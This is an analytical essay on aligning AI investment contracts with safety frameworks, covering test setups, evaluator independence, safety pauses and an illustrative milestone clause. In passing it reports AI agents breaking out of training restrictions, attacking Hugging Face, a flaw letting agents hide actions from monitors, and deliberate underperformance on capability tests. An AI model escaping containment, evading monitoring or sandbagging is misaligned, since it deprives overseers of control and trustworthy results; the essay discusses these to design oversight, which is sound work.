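### Test setup and elicitation

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small game-like worlds without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the result. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as he reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

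Suppose an investor had promised a developer $600 million when its model "scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3", and the model had the same two scores as Astra. If the contract's annex on the test says "on the standard setup", the investor owes nothing. If it says "on a setup suited to the model", the investor owes the full amount. If the annex doesn't mention the setup, each side can cite a genuine score in court.

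Both scores are valid. The standard setup lets an investor compare developers, and Claude Fable 5.2 beats Astra on it. The adapted setup is closer to what the model can do for someone who puts effort into using it, as a determined attacker would. So safety staff should look at the 100%, and an investor who wants a fair comparison should look at the 70.3%. A developer that thinks only of money would prefer to show investors the 100% and safety staff the 70.3%.

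ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning, and none of the three large developers' capability thresholds depends on it. But somebody also has to choose the setup for tests of hacking or biology.

The Frontier Model Forum asks testers to use consistent prompts when they compare models, and to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a very capable model can score badly on a hacking test by refusing. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. Safety staff therefore need results from a version that doesn't refuse. The investor might fairly object that customers will never be able to buy that version.

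The result also depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. If a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A contract that pays out at 90% would be triggered if three attempts counted but not if only one did. A customer who can't easily check the work needs the first attempt to be right, whereas an attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked can try a hundred times. The contract and the safety policy may therefore have good reasons, apart from money, to count attempts differently.

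Unless the test is large, luck can decide whether a model near the threshold passes. A model with a true success rate of 88% has about a one-in-three chance of scoring at least 90% on a test of 100 tasks, but only about a 3% chance on a test of 1,000.

### When the test counts

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on the date. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy in force since July 2026, under which Anthropic crosses the threshold when its models are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more computing power.

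In an August risk report on the models it had on July 15, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its filing to list its shares, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, wrote the next day that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

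No known payment depends on this threshold. If one did, with a deadline of September 30, Anthropic's August report would have indicated that no payment was due. METR's review, published 113 days after the date it covered, would have supported a claim that the threshold had been reached in time. The contract would have to specify whether the ability must exist, the test must be run or the report must be published before the deadline.

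The August report and the filing also addressed different readers. They came months apart and progress was fast, so both could have been accurate. Still, "not yet" in a safety report and "imminently" in a prospectus are roughly what split reporting would produce, so a reviewer should ask to see the evidence behind each.

A failed test result goes out of date faster than a pass, because a model that failed a hacking test in March may pass it in May with better tools, while a model that has passed keeps the ability. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before further training. A safety team therefore has to keep testing, though an investor may be content with a single test.

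### What outside evaluators can settle

METR had unusual access to Anthropic while it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

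METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

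Anthropic's threshold is exactly two. If a contract had paid for progress at "twice its earlier pace", the investor could have defended a figure of 1.4 and the developer 2.8, both from METR, the same careful evaluator. METR could not remove the uncertainty, but an outsider can take the choice of figure away from the party that gains from it, provided that the contract fixes the method beforehand.

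Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of Anthropic's August report was less sure than the public one. The private version gave a central estimate of just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately describes 1.97, but "about two" would have told the public more.

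Outsiders relying on METR's published findings could check very little. Under the terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

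A contract could let the investor see more than the public does and require the investor to keep it confidential. But Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a developer would be reluctant to share its best research indicators with an investor that also funds its rival. An evaluator who sees everything and tells the investor only "pass" or "fail" would avoid this problem, though the investor would have to trust the evaluator.

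In another review, in October, METR examined a report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

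In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) again accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but later tests of the model had been reassuring. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. The mistake was small and may have been innocent, but it made the model look less capable, and someone who read only the summary could hardly have caught it.

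A safety team can respond to "probably, but the evidence is thin" by taking precautions and continuing to investigate, but that answer is not much use to an investor who must either pay $600 million or not. Before the parties name an outside evaluator, they need to turn the question into one the evaluator can answer with yes or no.

Things other than money can also compromise an evaluator. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR disclosed this and had a colleague review that person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised their redactions. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached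 a conclusion on this. A volunteer evaluator has to accept such a change unless it has a contractual right of access.

### How medicine and commerce handle interested judges

The FDA has dealt for decades with people who test a product and stand to gain from the result. Under 21 CFR Part 54, a company that applies for approval of a drug or device must disclose whether clinical investigators, the doctors who run trials, could be paid more if the trial went well. It must also disclose any patents or similar rights they hold in the product, other payments to them of $25,000 or more beyond the cost of the study, and holdings of more than $50,000 in a publicly traded sponsor. The interests of a spouse or dependent child count too, and the company must describe what it did to limit bias.

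The rule doesn't forbid any of these interests. If the FDA thinks one of them casts serious doubt on the data, it can audit the data, ask for a new analysis or another study, or refuse to rely on the trial.

An AI contract would need to change this rule in two ways before copying it. First, the detailed disclosures would have to cover employees. Part 54 requires them only for investigators who don't work for the sponsor, and the sponsor just identifies those who do. Most capability testers work for the developer, and many hold its shares. Second, the disclosures would have to cover a financial interest in either result. Part 54 is aimed at people who profit from a favourable one. With a shared threshold, a tester may profit if the model reaches it, because that triggers the payment, or if the model falls short, because reaching it could delay the launch, which would hurt the share price.

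In drug trials, data monitoring committees separate the people who see the early results from those with a financial interest in them. Each committee is a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who review the results while the trial is still running. They can usually see how patients on the drug compare with the others, while the sponsor's staff cannot. Under rules written beforehand, they may recommend stopping the trial because the drug is harming people, because it plainly works or because the trial has no real chance of success, but the sponsor makes the decision. The sponsor pays the committee members, though FDA guidance warns against choosing people with a serious financial stake in the outcome.

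An AI developer could send raw test results to a committee like this before they reach the executives who know what a pass is worth. Secrecy would be weaker than in medicine, because an AI company's engineers use the model every day and will have a good idea of what it can do, while a drug company's staff can't tell which patients took the drug. The committee would protect the scoring and the decision to stop testing, rather than keep the model's abilities secret.

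Commercial contracts more often give an expert the power to decide. For instance, the buyer and seller of a company may agree in advance to accept an accountant's answer if they dispute a figure after the sale. Unless the parties agree otherwise, Delaware judges generally let such an expert decide factual questions within the expert's field but interpret the contract themselves. An expert is well suited to decide whether a model solved 900 of 1,000 listed tasks on a stated setup, but poorly suited to decide whether it amounts to AGI, which is the question Microsoft and OpenAI planned to put to a panel.

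Parties often form a panel by choosing one member each and letting those two choose a chair. This balances the panel only when the parties want different answers. If reaching the threshold would require a developer to adopt expensive safeguards and an investor to pay, both may want the panel to find that the model has not reached it. Neither then has a reason to pick a member who will argue that it has. A panel ruling on a shared threshold should therefore include someone independent of both parties, such as a member appointed by a standards body.

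### One report for both purposes

Linked reporting reduces the developer's temptation to distort many of these choices. The developer has to pick one setup, one date and one tester for both the payment and the precautions, so the two results it wants in the opening table conflict. The temptation shrinks to the difference between the payment's value and the cost of the safeguards. Linking also lets the safety team use whatever the investor pays for, which might be a larger test, an outside evaluator or access that no volunteer could demand.

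The drawback of relying on a single test is that its errors mislead everyone. Suppose a test misses 20% of the models that are above the threshold and wrongly classifies 10% of those below it as above it. Under linked reporting, whenever the test misses a model, the developer isn't paid, the model goes without the safeguards it needs, and there is no other result that could reveal the error. A second test helps, but the parties then have to decide how to combine the two results. The table assumes that both tests have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

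| What counts as a pass | Models above the threshold that fail | Models below the threshold that pass |
|---|---|---|
| A pass on the only test | 20% | 10% |
| A pass on either of two tests | 4% | 19% |
| A pass on both tests | 36% | 1% |

A safety team will want the rule in the middle row because, for it, missing a model that has the capability is the more serious mistake. An investor will want the rule in the bottom row because it doesn't want to pay for a capability the model lacks. Linked reporting makes them share one rule, so one of them has to use a rule that doesn't suit its purpose.

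They could instead share the evidence but apply different rules to it, requiring safeguards after a pass on either test and payment only after a pass on both. Both sides would receive the same scores, so the developer couldn't hide a result from either. But a model above the threshold would then have a 96% chance of triggering the safeguards and only a 64% chance of triggering the payment. For an honest developer to break even, the payment would have to be one and a half times the cost of the safeguards. If it were less, the developer would again benefit from testing half-heartedly.

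If the payment is large enough, sharing the evidence under two fixed rules is better, because it cuts the proportion of dangerous models that the tests miss from 20% to 4%. If it isn't, the parties can keep one rule and work on a better test. Either way, the second test is much less useful if it resembles the first, because two hacking tests that use the same tools, or testers who prepare the model in the same way, will tend to miss the same models.

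## Writing and managing the contract and the safety policy together

A better test makes a result harder to distort, but the contract still sets how much money depends on that result. The parties can choose from nine kinds of contract term that reduce the conflict with the safety framework. Each has a drawback, and some make each other less effective.

| Term | What it fixes | What it costs | Who would resist it | How it fails |
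|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on dates or revenue | No capability test releases money | The investor may fund a programme that isn't working | Investors, if the trigger is a date | A revenue target still rewards an early release |
| Pay only once safeguards are verified | The developer can't collect the money and skip the precautions | Outside checks and a later payment | Developers short of cash | The safeguards cost more than the payment is worth |
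| Toll the deadline, meaning stop the clock, during a safety pause | A pause no longer forfeits the payment | The investor's money stays committed for longer | Investors | The developer keeps working during the pause |
| Name safety as a permitted reason in the efforts clause | A genuine pause is not a breach | Sellers carry more of the risk of delay | Founders and other sellers | A buyer uses safety as a pretext |
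| Pay in small steps | No single result is worth much | More tests and more administration | Whoever pays for the tests | Each step is too small to offset the safeguards |
| Recover money after a false certification | A false pass earns less | The developer can't safely spend the money at once | Developers and their lenders | The money has gone, or nobody detects the lie |
| Keep staff who gain from the payment out of the threshold decision | Nobody judges their own bonus | The decision loses some expert votes | Founders and executives | Nearly everyone owns shares |
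| Fix the version of the framework | The developer can't move its own payment trigger | The wording goes out of date | The developer's policy staff | The named test disappears |
| Tell the board and evaluators about the trigger | They know which results need a closer look | Some commercial secrecy | Both parties | The board wants the payment too |

### Paying on dates or revenue

The simplest fix is to stop tying payments to capability. OpenAI and Microsoft apparently did this in April 2026, when they replaced a clause about general intelligence with fixed dates and a cap. A fixed date can't be brought forward by a flattering test result or pushed back by a safety finding.

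If the second payment has a fixed date, the investor must commit the full amount before seeing how the model performs. In the earlier tranche example, the investor risked $400 million while the model was unproven. With a fixed date, it would risk the whole $1 billion. To limit that risk, the investor could ask for a right to cancel once a year for any reason. A developer that feared cancellation would still want good results to show, but no single score would release the money.

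Investors will accept a revenue target more readily, though it leaves the pressure on the release date. Extending the revenue period by the full length of any safety delay would relieve that pressure, but it would more than make up for the lost sales. The developer in the earlier example needed $9 billion in six months, and expected $1.25 billion a month from existing products and $0.4 billion a month from a new model. A 27-day delay would cost it about $0.36 billion in sales. Adding 27 days to the end of the period would bring in about $1.5 billion, because the existing products would keep selling too.

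A fairer contract would lower the target by $0.4 billion for each month of delay, with that rate set at signing. If the model then sells better or worse than forecast, one side loses a little, but nobody has to argue about sales forecasts during a safety review.

### Making verified safeguards a condition of payment

A condition precedent is something that must be true before a payment is due. Here it would be an outside evaluator's finding that the safeguards for a capability threshold are in place and working. OpenAI's proposal that developers should document their safety before continuing a training run has the same structure, except that the developer would receive permission to train instead of a payment.

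The table shows what the developer keeps, in billions of dollars, when the model really is above the threshold. As before, M is the payment's net value to the developer and C is the cost of the safeguards and delay, here $0.7 billion.

| What the contract requires | What the developer does | M is 1.0 | M is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passed test | Skips the safeguards | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| A passed test | Installs them | 0.3 | −0.2 |
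| A passed test and verified safeguards | Skips them | 0 | 0 |
| A passed test and verified safeguards | Installs them | 0.3 | −0.2 |

With the payment M at $1.0 billion, the condition turns the developer's $0.7 billion gain from skipping the safeguards into a $0.3 billion loss. With M at $0.5 billion, the developer would lose $0.2 billion by qualifying, so it does better to forgo the payment and skip the safeguards. The investor then avoids paying for an unprotected model, but the public is no safer.

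To close that gap, the investor can enlarge the payment or help fund the safeguards. A larger tranche is expensive, because at the earlier example's rate of $60 million of value for a $600 million tranche, raising M by $0.2 billion would take about $2 billion of extra investment. A $0.2 billion grant for safeguards would have the same effect, but the investor would get no shares for it, so an investor with enough cash may prefer the larger tranche.

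The developer bears the cost unless someone else agrees to share it. OpenAI, for example, said it would not bill customers for its new monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The contract could pay the $1.0 billion in 14 monthly instalments of about $71 million, each due only if the safeguards still work, so that the developer has a reason to keep them in place after the first payment. If C is again $50 million a month, the developer would earn about $21 million more than it spent in each month it kept the safeguards. The developer would also wait longer for its money, which lowers M and hurts most if it is short of cash.

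The effect of the safeguards condition also depends on what the deadline covers. In the earlier example, rushing to meet a month-12 deadline delayed the safeguards from month 14 to month 17. If the deadline applies only to the test, the safeguards condition barely weakens the reason to rush, because the developer passes in month 12 and collects in month 17. If the deadline covers both the test and the safeguards, the developer earns nothing by rushing the test. But the developer would also miss the deadline under the careful plan, so it may press the evaluator to approve unfinished safeguards. The parties can avoid this by setting the deadline well after they expect the safeguards to be ready.

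In an acquisition, the buyer usually installs the safeguards and also owes the money. If the earnout is due only once the safeguards are in place, the buyer could avoid paying it by installing them slowly. The founders should insist that this condition lapses if the buyer hasn't installed the safeguards within a stated time. The safety framework would still require the safeguards after the condition lapsed.

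### Splitting the payment into steps

If the parties spread an M of $1.0 billion evenly over ten test scores, each score is worth $0.1 billion, so the developer has much less to gain by inflating any one result.

However, if the capability threshold sits at one of those scores, crossing it still costs the developer $0.7 billion but now brings in only $0.1 billion, so hiding the result saves $0.6 billion. Under linked reporting, with the whole payment due at the threshold, hiding the result would have lost the developer $0.3 billion. Paying in small steps therefore protects the investor from exaggeration but removes most of the developer's reward for reporting a dangerous capability.

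The parties can get some of both benefits by making $0.7 billion due at the capability threshold, conditional on verified safeguards, and spreading the other $0.3 billion over six lower scores at $50 million each. The payment at the threshold would then equal the cost, so the developer would gain nothing by hiding or inventing a pass.

This depends on an estimate of C that the parties make at signing, perhaps years before anyone installs the safeguards. Such estimates can be badly wrong. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research.

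### OpenAI's pauses and a contract deadline

OpenAI paused work twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and the first pause had no clear beginning or end. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. On August 18, when OpenAI announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, some work on its Astra model was continuing and much of it was still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work was first in the queue. If a contract suspended a milestone's deadline during "a safety pause", a judge would have to decide which of these dates counted, so the contract should name the specific work the milestone depends on.

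The second pause was easier to date. On September 20 an AI agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so the pause would have had little immediate effect on a revenue target.

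OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause: confirming that it had closed the gap, and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own defences to find weaknesses). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, then fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, without internet access.

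Suppose another developer had the same pause and had to pass a test by September 30 to collect a $1.0 billion payment. On September 20 it needed four more days of work and planned to run the test on September 24.

| | Without tolling | With tolling |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | September 30 | October 11 |
| Earliest test after the pause | October 5 | October 5 |
| Result | The developer loses the payment | The developer can pass with six days to spare |

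Without tolling, the developer would have had a billion-dollar incentive to delay the pause until after the test. Even a finished model could have missed the deadline, because a pause like OpenAI's covers evaluation as well as training.

The length of the extension depends on when the clock stops. OpenAI stopped the affected run first, paused the rest "subsequently", and published its report on September 25. If the clock had not stopped until that day, tolling would have added six days instead of 11, and the new deadline would have been October 6, with one day to spare.

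Adding the same number of days to the deadline may not be enough. OpenAI did not restart the run in which the incident happened, and planned a new one with more alignment work. If the hypothetical milestone had depended on such a run, and the replacement took 40 days from October 1, the developer could not have tested the model until November 10, 30 days after the extended deadline. A fair clause would therefore add the time it takes to repeat abandoned training. The investor will want an upper limit on the extension, since its money stays committed during that time.

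The clause also needs to set a minimum length for the pauses it counts. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff must pause a run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Without a minimum, the parties would have to track every such pause, however short.

### Whether tolling invites false safety excuses

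An investor may object that a developer with a failing model will claim to have found a safety problem. Online commenters raised this suspicion in August. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that they asked what evidence would let an outsider check that OpenAI had finished its security work, and whether other laboratories would start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. It also cites reports that OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed with the company's growth. Quarterly revenue had risen 18% to $6.7 billion, while the operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

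None of this is evidence that OpenAI's pause was an excuse, and a company with impatient shareholders also has a strong reason not to pause.

A developer gains less from a false excuse than the investor fears, provided that work really stops. In an 11-day pause, the developer loses 11 days of work and tolling extends the deadline by 11 days, so a developer that was a month behind is still a month behind. It gains mainly if it keeps improving the model while the clock is stopped. The evaluator therefore has to confirm that work stopped, which computing records can show, but doesn't have to judge whether the danger was serious enough to justify stopping.

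AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a similar job for outside auditors, who would have extensive access inside AI companies and check how the companies divide their computing power. Records of computing use can't show what researchers are thinking, and researchers may use a pause to plan better training methods, which is another reason for an upper limit.

OpenAI has already asked two outside safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how its models behaved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) says that the two would publish the terms, scope and findings of their work.

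But outside evaluators can confirm a fault without confirming that it has been fixed. In October, METR and Redwood reported on a separate pilot review from earlier in the year, which had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, BNN Bloomberg reports. A contract that requires confirmation should give the evaluator enough access to check the repairs as well as the faults. The clock should stay stopped during that check, or the developer will have a reason to restart before the check is finished.

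The investor also needs to be told when the pause ends. OpenAI announced on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had resumed frontier training 22 days earlier. An investor relying on public statements would not have known until then that the clock was running again.

Tolling extends the deadline by the length of a pause, but founders could still sue over the slow progress. The efforts clause should therefore name safety as a permitted reason for delay, as the J&J contract did. Founders will object less to this if they also get tolling, because a pause then delays their payment without cancelling it.

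The clause should judge a pause by the developer's own framework and its treatment of its other models, not by what rivals do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. If the clause allowed comparisons with rivals, founders could quote that argument in court.

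### Taking money back after a false certification

A recovery clause makes the developer repay what it obtained with a false certificate. This alone is a weak deterrent. If a developer falsely claims a pass to collect $1 billion and has a 25% chance of being caught, it will on average repay $250 million and keep $750 million.

The clause works better with linked reporting, because a false pass then also requires $0.7 billion of safeguards and so earns only $0.3 billion. An expected repayment of $0.25 billion removes most of that gain, and a 30% chance of detection removes all of it.

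Recovering the money protects the investor far more than the public. It has no effect on a developer that hides a dangerous ability, because that developer was never paid.

Microsoft has a "no-fault" policy for recovering executives' cash and shares after misconduct or a restatement of its accounts, according to Fintool's *Judson Althoff*. Under a no-fault rule, the company doesn't have to prove that someone meant to deceive. In an AI contract, the rule would suit errors about plain facts, such as how many attempts the model had or which tools it used, but it would be harsh on an expert judgement that later turned out to be mistaken. The clause should also exempt honest errors that the developer finds and reports promptly, or the developer will have a reason never to repeat a test it has passed.

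The developer may have spent the money on chips by the time anyone detects a false certificate. To limit this risk, the investor can hold part of the money back. Holding back $200 million for a year would cost a developer with a 12% cost of capital about $24 million. Monthly instalments give the investor similar protection, because it can stop paying.

### Who decides, and under which rules

OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Sam Altman used to sit on that committee but had left it by September 2024, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*. His departure removed the chief executive from the oversight, but executives who own shares could still decide on the recommendations.

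The parties can exclude from voting anyone whose own pay depends on the particular trigger. Excluding every shareholder would leave few voters who understand the model. If a payment is worth $1 billion to the developer, an engineer with 0.01% of the shares gains about $100,000, while a founder with a tenth of a $1 billion earnout gains $100 million. The founder should be able to give evidence about what the model can do, but should not vote.

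The board's safety committee and the evaluator should know the size of the payment, its deadline and the result that triggers it. The people who score individual answers should not be told, because it could sway their scoring. Investors may resist disclosing these terms because they treat them as trade secrets, but the committee and the evaluator can agree to keep them confidential.

The developer could build this into reports it already makes. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets up a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing cases of unintended model behavior, and came with six such reports. A contract could require similar reports, and require the developer to state in each one whether a payment depends on the model concerned.

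The contract should also copy the threshold and its safeguards into an annex, so a later edit to the framework can't change them. If payment depends on keeping the original safeguards, a developer that weakens its framework to save $0.7 billion loses $1.0 billion.

However, an annex becomes outdated. Axios reports that when OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. The annex should allow stricter safeguards to replace the old ones, and it should name a replacement test in case the original is no longer available. Auris had no such replacement when the FDA changed the company's regulatory route.

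### Pay linked to security at Microsoft

A company can also pay its executives for taking precautions. Microsoft based part of chief executive Satya Nadella's annual cash bonus on security and reported the result in its 2025 proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before their annual vote.

Security had a 10% weight in Nadella's bonus, and the independent directors scored it at 140% out of a possible 200%. His target bonus was 300% of his salary, or $7.5 million, so security earned him $7.5 million × 10% × 140% = $1.05 million. A score of 100% would have earned him $300,000 less. His target share award for the year was $50 million, and its final size depended on business goals and the return to shareholders.

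The directors mostly cited Nadella's activities as their reasons. He had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to a security project, started a European cybersecurity programme and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. The directors also credited him with "quantifiable progress" in all six parts of the project, but their summary gives no figures for it, such as a percentage fall in successful attacks.

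The statement doesn't show whether the bonus made Microsoft's products safer, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the engineering project. The next year Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million because of weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). Microsoft's security payment was tiny compared with the drug companies' research bonuses, which made up about a quarter of executives' variable pay and seem to have worsened Phase 2 results.

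An AI developer that copies the idea should make the bonus large enough to compete with what the same person gains from a capability milestone. It should also base the bonus on how well safeguards hold up in an outsider's staged attack, because a bonus for having few incidents gives staff a reason not to report them.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines most of these terms for a cash milestone payment in which the developer gives up no shares. Lawyers would have to define the capitalised words.

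> (a) The Investor shall pay the Developer $1.0 billion in 14 equal monthly instalments if, by June 30, 2028, the Evaluator certifies that the Model meets the Threshold and that the Safeguards work. Each instalment is due only while the Safeguards continue to work. (b) If the Evaluator cannot rule out that the Model meets the Threshold, the Investor shall pay $50 million for each month the Safeguards work, for up to three months. (c) If the Developer stops work on the Model under its Safety Framework for more than two days, and the Evaluator confirms this, the deadline in (a) is extended by the length of the stop plus the time needed to repeat abandoned training, up to 180 days in all. The stop does not breach any duty to pursue the Threshold if the Developer treats its comparable models the same way. (d) The Annex fixes the Threshold, its test, a successor test and the Safeguards. Later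 versions of the Safety Framework do not change them, but the Developer may adopt stricter Safeguards. (e) The Developer shall repay any instalment it obtained with false information, unless the error was honest and the Developer reported it within 30 days of finding it. (f) Before testing begins, the Developer shall give this clause to its board's safety committee and to the Evaluator. Nobody whose pay depends on this payment may vote on whether the Model meets the Threshold.

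Part (a) sets one deadline for the test and the safeguards, so the developer can't earn the money by getting ahead of its safeguards. The instalments of about $71 million exceed the assumed $50 million monthly cost of the safeguards. If that cost rose to $80 million, the developer would do better to give up the remaining instalments. The parties might therefore let an auditor adjust the sum each year.

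Part (b) covers results like OpenAI's with Astra. The investor would pay about $42 million for 25 days of uncertainty. This roughly matches the cost of the precautions and removes the developer's reason to declare the danger ruled out. An investor may well refuse, because it could pay up to $150 million for a model that never passes.

The two-day minimum in part (c) excludes brief alarms, and with the 180-day limit the investor knows how long its money could be tied up. The last sentence protects a developer that stops for safety reasons, but not one that stops this model while continuing with a similar one.

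Under part (d), the developer can still improve its framework but gains nothing under the contract by weakening it. The successor test matters most in a contract that runs for years. Part (e) distinguishes a lie from a mistake, and a court may have to decide which one occurred. Part (f) keeps ordinary shareholders involved.

The clause depends on an evaluator that both sides trust and that can withstand pressure. AI Futures Project expects AI companies to pressure outside risk assessors to find their models safe, and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist. The developer should therefore not be able to dismiss the evaluator unilaterally, or to cut its fee after an unwelcome result.

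### Warning signs for a reviewer

Once the parties sign the contract, a reviewer should put its deadlines and the dates of safety decisions on one calendar. Every sign in the checklist below can have an innocent cause, so each is a reason to ask for records before accusing anyone.

Results near the pass mark are easy to over-interpret. A model with a true success rate of 90% has about a 13% chance of scoring exactly 90 on a test of 100 tasks, so one such score means little. If three models with that ability each scored exactly 90, the chance of that happening by luck would be about 1 in 400.

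Scores just below the threshold deserve the same attention when reaching it would trigger expensive safeguards. AI Futures Project warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform. To detect this, it suggests training the model further on similar tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears, and having automated auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to do badly.

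When an investor report and a safety report disagree, the reviewer should first check their dates. According to Blockport, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revise them if further training changes what a model can do. If the safety report is older than the claim to investors, the disagreement may only mean that the revision is late, but the developer should then explain the delay.

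| Warning sign | Possible innocent cause | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The developer edits a threshold shortly before or after a payment date | Developers revise their frameworks every few months | Who proposed the edit and when, and the model's result under the old wording |
| The test setup changes after a first result | Better tools have become available | Scores for the same model on both setups |
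| A result falls just over the line and releases money | Luck | A record of every attempt, and a retest on new questions |
| A result falls just under the line and avoids safeguards | Luck, or a model that refuses dangerous tasks | A retest with more elicitation on a version that doesn't refuse |
| The contract report and the safety report disagree | They cover different dates or versions of the model | Both sets of raw scores, matched by date and version |
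| A pause begins just after a test or ends just before a deadline | Coincidence | The original alert, the decision to pause and the computing records |
| The developer asks the investor to pay early or waive a condition | It needs cash | A list of safety findings that are still open |
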